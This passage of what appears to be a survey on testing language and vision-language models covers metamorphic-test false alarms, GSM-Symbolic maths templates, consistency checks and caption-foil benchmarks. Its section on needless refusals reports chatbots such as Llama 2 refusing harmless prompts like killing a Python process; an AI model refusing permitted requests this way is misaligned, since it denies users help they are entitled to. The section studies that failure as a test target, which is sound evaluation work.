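| Sentiment | 25% | 19% | 18% |
| Relation between two entities | 32% | 88% | 86% |

Within each task, the original answer was wrong about as often in pairs that passed as in pairs that failed. A violation is therefore little help in finding texts that the model had already got wrong. Many wrong answers stay the same after an edit and pass, while many violations come from a correct answer that the edit upset. (The very high figures in the last row are partly an artefact, because a relation can have several correct names and the researchers compared each answer with only one.)

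In about 11% of all pairs, the relation failed even though the original answer was correct. The researchers count these as faults that labelled data would miss, which slightly overstates the advantage of metamorphic testing. If an edit should leave the answer unchanged, the original label also applies to the edited text, so a tester who has the label can use it to check both answers.

### How many violations were real?

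The researchers then checked a sample of violations by hand, taking three from each combination of model, task and relation. They judged 62% to be real errors and 38% to be false alarms. The sample contained 967 violations according to the results section, but 937 according to the introduction and Terragni's later column. Three of the researchers divided the cases between them, and the paper reports no measure of agreement.

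If 62% of all violations were real failures, the true failure rate would be about 11% instead of 18%. This correction is rough because the sample weighted every relation equally, regardless of how often it failed. Cho and colleagues put the share of false alarms between 0% and 70%, depending on the relation and task.

Faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, so a reader has to guess the question. Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. In the question-answering task, 31% of false alarms occurred because the program didn't recognise two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. In the relation task, the model might call Charles II the "son" of Charles I in one answer and his "successor" in another, and both are correct.

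Earlier studies of metamorphic testing on language systems reported false-alarm rates from 0% to 57%, so 38% is not unusual. At that rate, though, someone has to read the violations before calling them bugs. Terragni suggests using the failure rate mainly to monitor a system, by choosing five to ten relations that suit it, running them after every change to the model or prompt, and looking for a rise. Many of the false alarms will recur in each run, so they affect the comparison less.

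The three models date from late 2023 to mid-2024, and nobody seems to have published results for the same 36 relations on models from 2026. The 18% figure is therefore a poor guide to current systems. Otmakhova and colleagues included GPT-5 in the tests described earlier and still found that models were sensitive to edits, especially negation.

### Fault or randomness?

Because a generative model's answers vary between runs, an invariance test can fail even when the edit had no effect. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the first with probability p on the original text and q on the edited one. If the runs are independent, the two answers differ with probability

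D = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If the edit has no effect, q equals p and D is 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p = 0.9. A model could therefore fail 18% of its invariance tests without reacting to the edits.

Repeated sampling can separate the two causes. Two runs on the original text differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs on the edited text differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these from D leaves exactly

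(p − q)²,

which is zero when the edit has no effect. For example, if the edit lowers the probability of the first answer from 0.9 to 0.5, the answers to the two versions differ 50% of the time. Randomness within each version accounts for 34 percentage points of this, and the edit for the other 16.

Many runs are needed to show that an edit affected the model's answers on a single pair. If the model gave the first answer nine times out of ten on the original and five times out of ten on the edited text, Fisher's exact test would put the probability of a gap at least that unusual at about 14% if the edit had no effect. With hundreds of pairs, a tester can average the excess disagreement across them, and even two runs of each version may give a useful overall figure.

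Setting the model to always choose the most probable token removes most of the randomness, but it can turn a tiny change in probability into a different answer. If an edit lowers the probability of a one-word answer from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer may flip every time the test is run. CheckList's tolerance of 0.1 deals with the same problem in classifiers, but many commercial chatbots don't reveal the probabilities a tester needs to apply it.

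Cho, Ruberto and Terragni reran each of the 99,099 failed pairs nine more times with the same edited texts. Of these pairs, 28% failed all ten runs and 62% failed at least six. The researchers concluded that randomness was not a major concern.

That seems right for the pairs that failed every time. If there are two possible answers and the edit has no effect, D is at most 50%, so a pair that failed once has at most a 1 in 512 chance of failing the next nine times. The conclusion is less secure for the other 72%. Free-text answers can vary in many ways, so two of them may differ more than half the time by chance alone. The researchers did not compare repeated answers to the same unedited text, which would have directly measured how often answers differ by chance.

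Repeating the runs also doesn't remove false alarms. Among the violations that the researchers had checked by hand, 21% of the real errors recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty edits. A typo that makes a question unreadable, for example, does so in every run. Violations that recur are unlikely to be due to chance, but they still need checking by hand.

Random variation in a model's answers can also be a fault. If a user gets a wrong answer one time in ten, it is just as much of a problem when the wording of the question isn't the cause. Asking several times and taking the most common answer helps with random errors, but not when rewording the question makes the wrong answer the most common one.

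### Templated mathematics problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used templates to test whether language models can reason. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and replaced the names and numbers with slots. Each template included a formula for the right answer and conditions on the numbers, such as that a division should give a whole number. Filling each template 50 times produced 5,000 new questions, which in CheckList's terms form a minimum functionality test.

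The researchers also made harder versions with two extra clauses and another set with an irrelevant remark. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The right total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

These are some of the results for 25 models, in percent correct:

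| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

Accuracy also varied between the 50 sets of new questions, and it varied more when the numbers changed than when only the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning. The paper attracted wide attention, and later researchers questioned each part of the evidence.

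Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued that the variation between sets was to be expected. If a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, its number of correct answers has variance Np(1 − p). For Llama 3 8B, with N = 100 and p = 0.746, the standard deviation is 4.4 questions. The reported standard deviation was 2.9, so the scores varied less than this simple statistical model predicts.

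The reason is probably that some templates are easier than others. If template t has its own success probability pₜ, and p is now their average, the variance is

Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ) = Np(1 − p) − Σ (pₜ − p)²,

which is smaller whenever the probabilities differ. A model that always solved 75 templates and never solved the other 25 would get exactly 75 every time.

The new questions also contained larger numbers. In the paper's example template, the original total is 62 toys, but the new totals range from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues used simple addition tests to estimate how often Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right. Their estimates were 82.1% with the paper's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is not far from the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template. For Llama, the gap was only 0.8 points.

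Critics also disputed whether the results were statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. But Phi-3.5-mini's original score of 88 correct answers out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 93%, which includes its new average of 82.1%. In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues stood by their method but accepted that the results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

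Each original question has 50 counterparts from the same template, and neither approach makes full use of this. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) did so by giving each template its own baseline difficulty. They reran 20 of the open models and found a significant change for eight. Four of those eight changes were no longer significant after they accounted for the size of the numbers in the questions.

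They also tried four other prompt formats on the eight models. For five of the models, the drop was no longer statistically significant under any of the four. For Microsoft's phi-2, it persisted when the prompt asked for an explanation in words but not when the model could write a short program to do the arithmetic. This suggests that phi-2's main weakness was calculation rather than working out what to calculate. A non-significant result doesn't prove there was no drop, because a test based on 100 original questions has limited power.

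The irrelevant remarks had caused much larger drops, which these statistical objections don't explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested them on newer models.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, reports March 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant remarks, so the experiment used remarks written by Opus 4.6. On all 945 usable questions, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged the remark truly irrelevant in only 117 of them. On those 117, accuracy fell by no more than two points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

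Some of the rejected remarks clearly affected the correct answer. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which changes the total. For such a question, the answer marked wrong may be right, so the test has the same flaw as a synonym swap that reverses the meaning of a review.

The filter may also have made the test too easy, because a language model may be more likely to call a remark irrelevant if language models find it easy to ignore. The line between irrelevant and ambiguous is not clear either. Opus 4.6, which judged the same remarks, would have kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. But the drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the questions that Opus kept. The 2024 models that subtracted the small kiwis made a real mistake, since small kiwis still count. The newer results are good evidence that current models usually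 ignore remarks that plainly don't matter, and they don't support the old claim that any irrelevant detail causes a collapse.

### Needless refusals

Chatbots trained to refuse dangerous requests can also learn to refuse harmless ones that sound similar. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) tests for this with 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. It builds on the same idea as Röttger and colleagues' earlier HateCheck, which paired hateful posts with harmless lookalikes. For example, a model should answer "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program, but refuse a similar question about killing a person.

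As with HateCheck, a score on one half is hard to interpret without the other, since a model that refuses everything handles every unsafe prompt correctly. Comparing responses to related prompts also helps to find the cause of a failure. If a model refuses the Python question but answers other questions about computer programs, it is probably reacting to the word "kill".

Free text is harder to score because a model may answer fully, refuse outright, or do something in between. Asked how to kill a computer program, for example, it may say it cannot help with violence and then explain how to stop the program. Röttger and colleagues therefore counted partial refusals separately. A script that searches for phrases like "I can't help" would mark the answer in this example as a refusal even though the user got what they needed.

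Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, refused more than a third of the safe prompts in *XSTest* outright when it ran with Meta's original system prompt, a standing instruction that told it to be safe. Without that instruction it refused far fewer. *XSTest* results therefore depend on the system prompt as well as the model, and may not apply to a product that uses the same model with a different prompt.

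### When nobody knows the right answer

Even experts cannot answer some questions. Nobody knows today whether a party will win an election in four years, but a forecaster who gives it a 60% chance of winning should also give it a 40% chance of not winning. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using such relations to test models on tasks where people cannot judge the answers.

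The researchers tested models on chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess program should give the same value to a position and its mirror image when the rules treat the two alike, but a leading program sometimes gave them very different values. GPT-4 made forecasts in which a sporting record got worse over time, which is impossible for a record. In the legal test, a model recommended bail for a defendant only after the researchers had added a crime to the defendant's criminal record. In each case, a non-expert could see that at least one answer was wrong or unreasonable.

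For forecasts, the relations come from probability theory. If A and B are events, then

- P(A) + P(not A) = 1
- P(A and B) ≤ P(A)
- P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

These are theorems, like the identity for sine. The test can still give a wrong result if the question about "not A" is not the exact opposite of the question about A, for example because the two questions have different deadlines.

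Small violations are inevitable when forecasts vary between runs, so a tester needs to measure their size. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures an inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader could sell the model one ticket on each candidate for 60 cents apiece, with each ticket paying one dollar if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most one dollar, so the profit is at least 20 cents whoever wins.

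A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. One that answers 50% to every question satisfies the first two rules but is useless. Paleka and colleagues nevertheless found that more consistent models tended to make more accurate forecasts, measured by the Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0). Consistency is therefore a useful early indication of forecast quality for questions that will take years to settle. The link could weaken if developers trained models to be consistent, because a model can satisfy the rules without learning anything about the world.

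Other methods look for invented facts by checking whether a model's responses are consistent. Zheng and colleagues describe SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers to one question and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the model is making something up. MetaQA rewrites an answer with synonyms and antonyms, then checks whether the model accepts the synonym version and rejects the antonym version. These methods can miss a false claim that the model repeats consistently.

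## Foils: captions with one deliberate error

A foil is a caption that someone has altered in one respect so that it no longer describes its image. For a photograph of a man shouting at a woman, "A woman shouts at a man" is a foil. A model that only recognises a man, a woman and shouting cannot tell the foil from the true caption, because both contain the same words.

Let s(i, t) be a model's image-text matching score for an image i and a text t. With a true caption c and a foil f, the test expects

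s(i, f) < s(i, c).

A foil test is a directional expectation test in which the tester edits the caption but not the image, and the score should fall. Unlike in CheckList's test with the added insult, even a small rise in the score counts as a failure.

The tester also knows that the caption is true and the foil false, which is more than testers know in most directional tests. The same pair can therefore supply two labelled cases for a minimum functionality test, in which the model judges separately whether each text matches the image. A model that passes the directional test can still fail this one.

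### FOIL-COCO: one wrong noun

In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) made foils by changing one noun in a caption from MS-COCO. MS-COCO is a collection of everyday photographs, each with at least five human-written captions and labels for the objects in it.

1. They paired nouns of the same broad kind, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle" and "bird" with "dog", which gave 472 pairs.
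2. They divided these pairs between training and test data, so that a model could not learn particular replacements by heart.
3. They replaced a noun only if more than one of the image's captions mentioned it, and only with an object that the labels did not list for that image.
4. They kept the foils that an image-captioning program found most probable, which cut about 3.3 million candidates to 297,268.

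Earlier researchers had made wrong captions by changing several parts of a correct one, for example by turning elephants in a grass field into giraffes in a dirt field. Shekhar and colleagues point out that the more a caption changes, the easier the error is to spot.

They set three tasks. The table gives results in percent, with the best model for each task.

| Task | Chance | Best model | People |
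|---|---|---|---|
| Is the caption right or wrong? | 50.0 | 64.1 | 92.9 |
| Which word is wrong? | 15.9 | 33.7 | 97.0 |
| What should the word be? | 1.4 | 22.2 | Not tested |

The human figures come from majority votes among three people on a sample of 984 image-caption pairs, and the 97.0% covers only foils that people had recognised as wrong. When all three had to be right, the score on the first task was 76.3%. Some of the mistakes were reasonable: all three people accepted a caption that put a cat next to "an opened keyboard" where the original caption had "laptop", and people rejected a true caption about a "drown and white dog" because of its typo.

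The best model on the first task accepted 91.9% of true captions but caught only 36.4% of foils, even after training on this kind of data. The best model on the third task, a captioning system that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, scored 42.2% on the first, which is below chance. The three tasks therefore do not simply measure one ability at three levels of difficulty.

Results for individual words reveal more than the averages. One model detected every foil that replaced "racket" with "glove" but none that replaced "bicycle" or "motorcycle" with "airplane". A bicycle looks nothing like an aeroplane, so the model was probably reacting to the word "airplane" rather than comparing it with the picture.

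### VALSE: six kinds of foil

Replacing nouns mainly tests whether a model recognises objects. In *VALSE*, Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) made foils for six features of language, which they call "pieces". They describe the benchmark as being in the spirit of CheckList, and they extended its perturbation code to build two of their foiling functions, the programs that turn a caption into a foil.

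| Piece | What the foiling function does | Caption / foil | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Adds or removes "no" | "There are no animals shown." / "There are animals shown." | 505 |
| Plurality | Switches between one and several | "some flowers" / "exactly one flower" | 851 |
| Counting | Replaces the number | "There are four zebras." / "There are six zebras." | 2,459 |
| Spatial relations | Replaces the preposition | A knife "on a table" / "underneath a table" | 535 |
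| Actions | Replaces the verb or swaps the participants | "A man shouts at a woman." / "A woman shouts at a man." | 1,597 |
| Coreference | Reverses a yes/no answer | "Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? No." / "… Yes." | 812 |

The existence pairs come from questions and answers about photographs. A template turns "How many animals are shown?" and the answer "0" into "There are 0 animals shown." Replacing "0" with "no" gives the caption, "There are no animals shown," and deleting "0" gives the foil, "There are animals shown." If the answer is 1 or more, the sentence without a number is the caption and the one with "no" is the foil. Half the pairs are of each type, so "no" is equally common in captions and foils.

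For plurality, changing "some flowers" to "a flower" would not make the caption false, because a vase that holds some flowers also holds a flower. The function therefore writes "exactly one flower". If that phrase appeared only in foils, it would identify them, so the function also adds similar phrases to true captions, such as the odd but true "Exactly one row of motorcycles parked together on a grass yard".

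The counting test has three parts. In the balanced part, each number is about as common in captions as in foils. Another part uses only the numbers 0 to 3. In the adversarial part, the true number is always 4 or more and the foil is always 3 or less, which penalises models that prefer small numbers because those are common in training data. But a model that always preferred the larger number would score 100% on this part, so an adversarial score is hard to interpret without the balanced one. In 2021, the model ViLBERT scored 73.7% on the adversarial part and 58.6% on the balanced part, which suggests that it leaned towards larger numbers.

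The coreference piece tests its target capability less directly than the other pieces do. Replacing "she" with "he" in "A woman is driving a motorcycle. Is she wearing a helmet?" would make the text incoherent, so the foil reverses the answer and leaves the pronoun alone. A model can then fail because it does not understand a one-word answer of "yes" or "no". It can also pass by checking for a helmet anywhere in the picture, without working out whom "she" refers to.

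### Making sure a foil is false

For a pair to be valid, Parcalabescu and colleagues require three things:

- The foil differs minimally from the caption.
- The foil does not accurately describe the image.
- Independent judges agree that the caption, but not the foil, is accurate.

The researchers also wanted foils to be as natural as captions, because a model might reject an odd sentence without using the image. They used masked language models to find replacement prepositions and verbs that fit the sentence. They then used a program to score the plurality and preposition foils for grammar, and kept those that scored at least 0.8. Some odd foils remained, such as the action foil "A ball throws a tennis player."

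A foil can also turn out to be true. To catch such cases, the researchers used a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave it the caption as the premise and the foil as the conclusion. If the foil follows from a true caption, it must be true as well. Their example starts from the caption "A mother scolds her son":

| Possible foil | Relation to the caption | Usable? |
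|---|---|---|
| "A mother encourages her son." | Contradicts it | Yes |
| "A mother camps with her son." | Neither follows nor contradicts | Only if the image shows no camping |
| "A mother talks to her son." | Follows from it | No |

For plurality and prepositions, the researchers kept only foils that the model classified as contradicting the caption. In a hand-checked sample of 60 plurality pairs, none of those classifications was wrong. For actions, however, up to 97.1% of the foils that the model classified as following from the caption did not. Filtering would have removed many good foils, so the researchers left the actions to human judges.

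In the last check, three people saw each pair's image with both texts, without knowing which was the caption, and could choose one text, both, neither or "I cannot tell". A pair stayed in if at least two of them chose only the caption. Of all pairs, including 1,000 from FOIL-COCO, 87.7% passed. The share was lowest in a small part of the coreference piece, at 73.8%, and highest for existence, at 94.6%.

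All three people agreed on 73.6% of the accepted pairs. On each of the rest, one of the three did not choose only the caption, so if a model gets a few percent of VALSE wrong, the cause may be doubtful pairs rather than a weakness in the model. These judgements also don't provide a human score to compare with models. Pairs were accepted only if a majority chose the right answer, so majority voting would score 100%.

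### Four ways to score a pair

Some models return only a matching score. Others also have a threshold above which they label an image and text as a match. For a model with a threshold, let p_c be the share of captions that it labels as matching and p_f the share of foils that it labels as not matching. Parcalabescu and colleagues call these "precision" and "foil precision", although statisticians would call p_c the recall on captions. Accuracy with a threshold and min(p_c, p_f) are built from these two shares, while pairwise accuracy and AUROC compare the matching scores directly:

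- **Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the caption scores higher than the foil for the same image.
- **Accuracy with a threshold** is (p_c + p_f)/2 when there are as many captions as foils.
- **min(p_c, p_f)** is the smaller of the two shares. It is zero for a model that always gives the same answer.
- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen caption scores higher with its image than a randomly chosen foil does with its own, usually different, image.

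Suppose a model with a threshold of 0.5 gives these scores:

| | Caption | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Image 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The caption scores higher than the foil for both images, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. But the model labels both texts for image 1 as matching and both texts for image 2 as not matching, so its accuracy is 50%. AUROC compares every caption with every foil, which gives four pairs. The caption scores higher in three of them, but image 2's caption (0.4) scores lower than image 1's foil (0.8), so AUROC is 75%.

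The smaller of p_c and p_f is also the upper limit on the share of pairs a model can get fully right, by accepting the caption and rejecting the foil. That share cannot fall below p_c + p_f − 1, because the model is wrong on the caption in 1 − p_c of pairs and on the foil in 1 − p_f.

### The first results

Parcalabescu and colleagues tested five models from 2019 to 2021. The best was ViLBERT 12-in-1, a version of ViLBERT with further training on 12 tasks. Its results, in percent, show how far the measures can diverge:

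| Test | Pairwise accuracy | Accuracy with threshold | p_c | p_f | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 95.6 | 89.0 | 85.0 | 93.1 | 96.3 |
| Plurality | 72.4 | 62.0 | 90.7 | 33.4 | 67.4 |
| Counting, balanced | 76.7 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| Spatial relations | 67.7 | 53.4 | 93.5 | 13.3 | 55.8 |
| Verb replaced | 65.9 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 47.8 | 61.3 |
| Participants swapped | 58.9 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 37.6 | 55.0 |
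| Coreference, main part | 75.7 | 54.4 | 92.9 | 15.8 | 59.8 |

The model could detect whether something was present, by every measure. On spatial relations, it labelled 86.7% of the foils as matching, although its pairwise accuracy of 67.7% looks moderately good. By the limits above, it labelled both the caption and the foil correctly for between 6.8% and 13.3% of those pairs.

A different threshold would not have helped, because an AUROC of 55.8% means that the scores of captions and foils overlap almost completely across images. Some images get high scores with almost any text about them, and changing one preposition moves the score much less than changing the image does. Pairwise accuracy removes this variation by comparing two texts for the same image, so it better measures whether the model reacts to the edit at all. It is also the right measure for a system that ranks candidate captions.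 Accuracy with a threshold matters more for a system that has to flag false captions one at a time.

The other models did worse. Averaged over all the tests and FOIL-COCO, ViLBERT without the extra training labelled 88.7% of captions as matching but rejected only 13.9% of foils. VisualBERT did the opposite, accepting 0.3% of captions and rejecting 97.3% of foils. Parcalabescu and colleagues suspect that this comes from its training, in which it was given an image with one true caption and had to predict whether a second sentence also matched. The mismatched sentences in that training usually differed from the true caption in many ways, whereas a foil is nearly identical to it. CLIP, which has no threshold for classifying a caption as matching, averaged 64.0% in pairwise accuracy, and on spatial relations it scored lower than language models given only the text.

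### Scoring models that answer in words

Most current vision-language models generate text and don't return a score for how well a text matches an image. One way to test them is to show the image with both the caption and the foil and ask which one fits, A or B. Another is to show the image with one text at a time and ask whether it matches, yes or no.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, used both methods on all of VALSE. They tested four open models with about 7 billion parameters each. These are averages in percent, again including FOIL-COCO:

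| Model | A or B | Yes or no | p_c | p_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 88 | 76 | 77 | 74 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 85 | 56 | 17 | 94 |
| BakLLaVA | 83 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 79 | 59 | 71 | 47 |

All four appear to beat the 75.1% average of ViLBERT 12-in-1, but the comparison favours them. The older model scored each text separately, while the newer ones were given both texts together and could pick the more plausible sentence. On yes/no questions, only mPLUG-Owl3 beat the older model's 63.2%.

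Parcalabescu and Frank take the gap between the two methods as a sign that the models rely on knowledge of language to choose between the texts. This probably explains part of the gap. However, BakLLaVA answered "no" to everything, so its answers reflect how it responds to the question format and can't be used to judge what it recognised in the pictures. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, built on the same language model, also leaned heavily towards "no".

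mPLUG-Owl3 had no such strong tendency overall, but the gap between its scores in the two formats was much larger on spatial relations than on existence. On existence, it scored 96% with A or B and 95% with yes or no. On spatial relations, it scored 84% with A or B and 59% with yes or no, because it accepted 75% of the foils when they were shown alone.

Published figures for "pairwise accuracy" are not always comparable. Parcalabescu and Frank use the term for the A-or-B choice, where guessing gives 50%. *From Training-Free to Adaptive* (2024) uses it for a stricter rule, in which a model must answer "yes" to the caption and "no" to the foil, and guessing gives 25%. BakLLaVA would score 83% by the first definition and 0% by the second.

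More recent models choose well between two texts. In *FewMMBench*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) tested 26 open models on items from VALSE and other benchmarks. With worked examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 90.8% of the plurality items and 94.0% of both the action and the coreference items (250 items per set). The worked examples probably contributed little, since four examples similar to the question raised this model's accuracy across all nine tasks in the benchmark only from 81.3% to 83.9%.

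The models in *FewMMBench* have at most 9 billion parameters, and the largest models of 2026 probably do better. On much of VALSE in its A-or-B form, doubtful pairs are therefore close to accounting for a good part of the remaining errors. Yes/no questions are harder and would distinguish better between strong models.

### Scoring by sentence probability

A tester can also avoid asking a question and compare how probable the model finds each sentence given the image. If a text t consists of tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, then

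log P(t | i) = log P(w₁ | i) + log P(w₂ | i, w₁) + …

and the sentence with the higher total wins. This needs access to the model's probabilities, but the model does not have to follow instructions about how to answer.

The drawback is that the total also depends on how natural the sentence is. By Bayes' rule, the caption's lead over the foil is

log P(c | i) − log P(f | i) = [log P(c) − log P(f)] + [log P(i | c) − log P(i | f)].

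The first bracket is the caption's lead without the image, and the second is the evidence from the image. Suppose the first bracket is −3 because the foil is the more natural sentence, and the second is 2 because the image favours the caption. The foil still scores 1 higher, even though the model responded to the image in the right direction. Length also affects the total, as in *BLiMP*, so some testers use perplexity, which is based on the average per token.

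Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, show how much the choice of method can matter. They used pairs from MAIA, an Italian benchmark built on 100 videos, with 1,600 pairs for each of three kinds of foil:

- **Spatial:** a little girl walks "on a carpet" / "on a path".
- **Temporal:** a girl hands someone a pizza "right after" / "before" cutting it.
- **Causal:** a girl is upset because of "a cockroach" / "a loud noise".

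The researchers always put both sentences in the prompt. To get a choice, they told the model to answer only A or B. To get a probability, they put each sentence where the model's reply would go and added up the log-probabilities of the sentence's tokens. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model chose the caption or gave it the higher probability.

| | Qwen2.5-VL, A or B | Qwen2.5-VL, probability | LLaVA-OneVision, A or B | LLaVA-OneVision, probability |
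|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Temporal | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Causal | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The method made almost no difference for spatial and causal foils. For temporal foils, Qwen2.5-VL scored well above chance when it chose between A and B, but below chance when scored by probabilities. A reader who saw only the A-or-B results would conclude that the model understands the order of events better than where things are, but would conclude the opposite from the probabilities alone.

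Much of the drop comes from the 523 pairs that Testa and colleagues group under "while". Qwen2.5-VL preferred the caption in only 13% of these pairs with the video and 12% without it, so the video hardly affected the outcome. Leaving these pairs out would raise its temporal score to about 58%, still far below 77%. Without the video, the same model preferred the caption in 82% of the "before" pairs but only 42% of the "after" pairs.

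A score so far below 50% is evidence that the model consistently prefers certain wordings, since a model that merely failed to follow the video would do no worse than chance. But the 77% is not a pure measure of temporal understanding either, because a model choosing between A and B can also rely on which sentence is more plausible. The A-or-B result better predicts how the model would do on multiple-choice questions, while the probabilities are a better guide to which description it would tend to write.

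Testa and colleagues also went beyond behavioural testing by intervening inside the models. They blocked the tokens of the written prompt from drawing on the video and compared sentence probabilities again. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell by 15.5 points on causal pairs and 11.8 on spatial pairs, but by only 5.1 on temporal pairs. This fits the other evidence that the video contributed least to the temporal decisions.

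### ColorFoil: one attribute

The same method can examine a single attribute in more depth. In *ColorFoil*, Samin, Ahmed and Rafee (2025) took about 5,000 captions from two photograph collections, all of which mention colours, and replaced each colour word with another chosen at random from a list of ten. "A blue bus" might become "a brown bus". If a caption mentioned several colours, they changed all of them, so some foils contain more than one error.

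They tested seven models with one, two or four foils per caption. A model had to rank the true caption above all of them, so chance falls from 50% to 20%. These are the results in percent for three of the models on the MS-COCO images:

| Model | One foil | Two foils | Four foils |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeTower | 97.3 | 95.7 | 92.6 |
| ViLT | 95.7 | 92.8 | 88.7 |
| CLIP | 84.4 | 76.2 | 67.4 |

CLIP is a dual encoder, which encodes image and text separately, while BridgeTower and ViLT process the two together. BridgeTower and ViLT did better, although they were trained on about 4 million images and CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. One possible reason is that a dual encoder has to summarise the picture without information about which colour the text mentions. The models also differ in their training methods, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

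CLIP's errors clustered on certain captions. With four foils, it got 67.4% of items right, but it would have got only about 51% right if it had an independent 15.6% chance of preferring each foil. The 2024 preprint of *ColorFoil* lists a few of these captions, including one about a surfer on a wave in "light blue water", for which CLIP preferred "light brown water".

Some of these clusters could come from doubtful foils, since people may disagree about whether a shirt is white or grey. Samin and colleagues checked a random sample by hand and found no problems, but they do not give the sample's size. They also did not have several people judge every pair, which VALSE did.

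## Checklists for objects, attributes and relations in images

VALSE reused some of CheckList's code for its foils. In *VL-CheckList*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adopted more of the method, first listing capabilities and then generating many small edits to test each one.

At the time, researchers usually compared vision-language models by training each one further on practical tasks, such as answering questions about photographs. Zhao and colleagues objected that a score on such a task reflects many abilities at once, and that some models cannot do every task. CLIP, for example, has no direct way to answer a question. All the models they wanted to compare could score how well a text matches an image, so VL-CheckList uses only that score and needs no further training.

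### The taxonomy and its sources

VL-CheckList has three capabilities, each with subdivisions:

| Capability | Subdivisions | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Size and position of the object in the image | "stick" becomes "apple" |
| Attribute | Colour, material, size, state, action | "a metal box" becomes "a wood box" |
| Relation | Spatial, action | A cat "on" a table becomes a cat "under" it |

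"Action" appears twice because "a standing person" describes one thing, while a cat catching a fish involves two.

The captions come from four collections of photographs whose contents people had labelled. Visual Genome (108,000 images) covers all three capabilities, VAW (72,000) covers only attributes, and SWiG (126,000) and HAKE (104,000) cover objects and relations. SWiG records who is doing what and with which tool, while HAKE records what people are doing with each part of the body. The program uses these labels to identify which word in a caption names an object, an attribute or a relation.

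For Visual Genome, Zhao and colleagues made the foils in four steps:

1. A language model turned words into vectors, and the program assigned each word to the nearest type, such as colour or material.
2. The program drew a random replacement of the same kind. A colour could only replace another colour.
3. It applied a threshold of 0.5 to the cosine similarity between the old and new words.
4. The researchers corrected unsuitable pairs by hand.

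Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the similarity had to be above or below 0.5. If above, some replacements would be near-synonyms and the foil might still be true; if below, many foils would be too easy. Both problems remained after the manual corrections. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, found foils that still matched their images. Bexte, Horbach and Zesch (2024), in *EViL-Probe*, found many pairs with no words in common, such as "blue cotton tee shirt" and "potato salad".

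### One caption, three foils

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the edits with a photograph of a black bear holding a stick. The scores here are invented:

| Text | Edit | Matching score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A black bear is holding a stick." | None | 0.80 | |
| "A black bear is holding an apple." | Object | 0.35 | Pass |
| "A red bear is holding a stick." | Attribute | 0.65 | Pass |
| "A black bear is throwing a stick." | Relation | 0.84 | Fail |

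VL-CheckList reports pairwise accuracy, so a case passes whenever the true caption outscores the foil, and guessing gives 50%.

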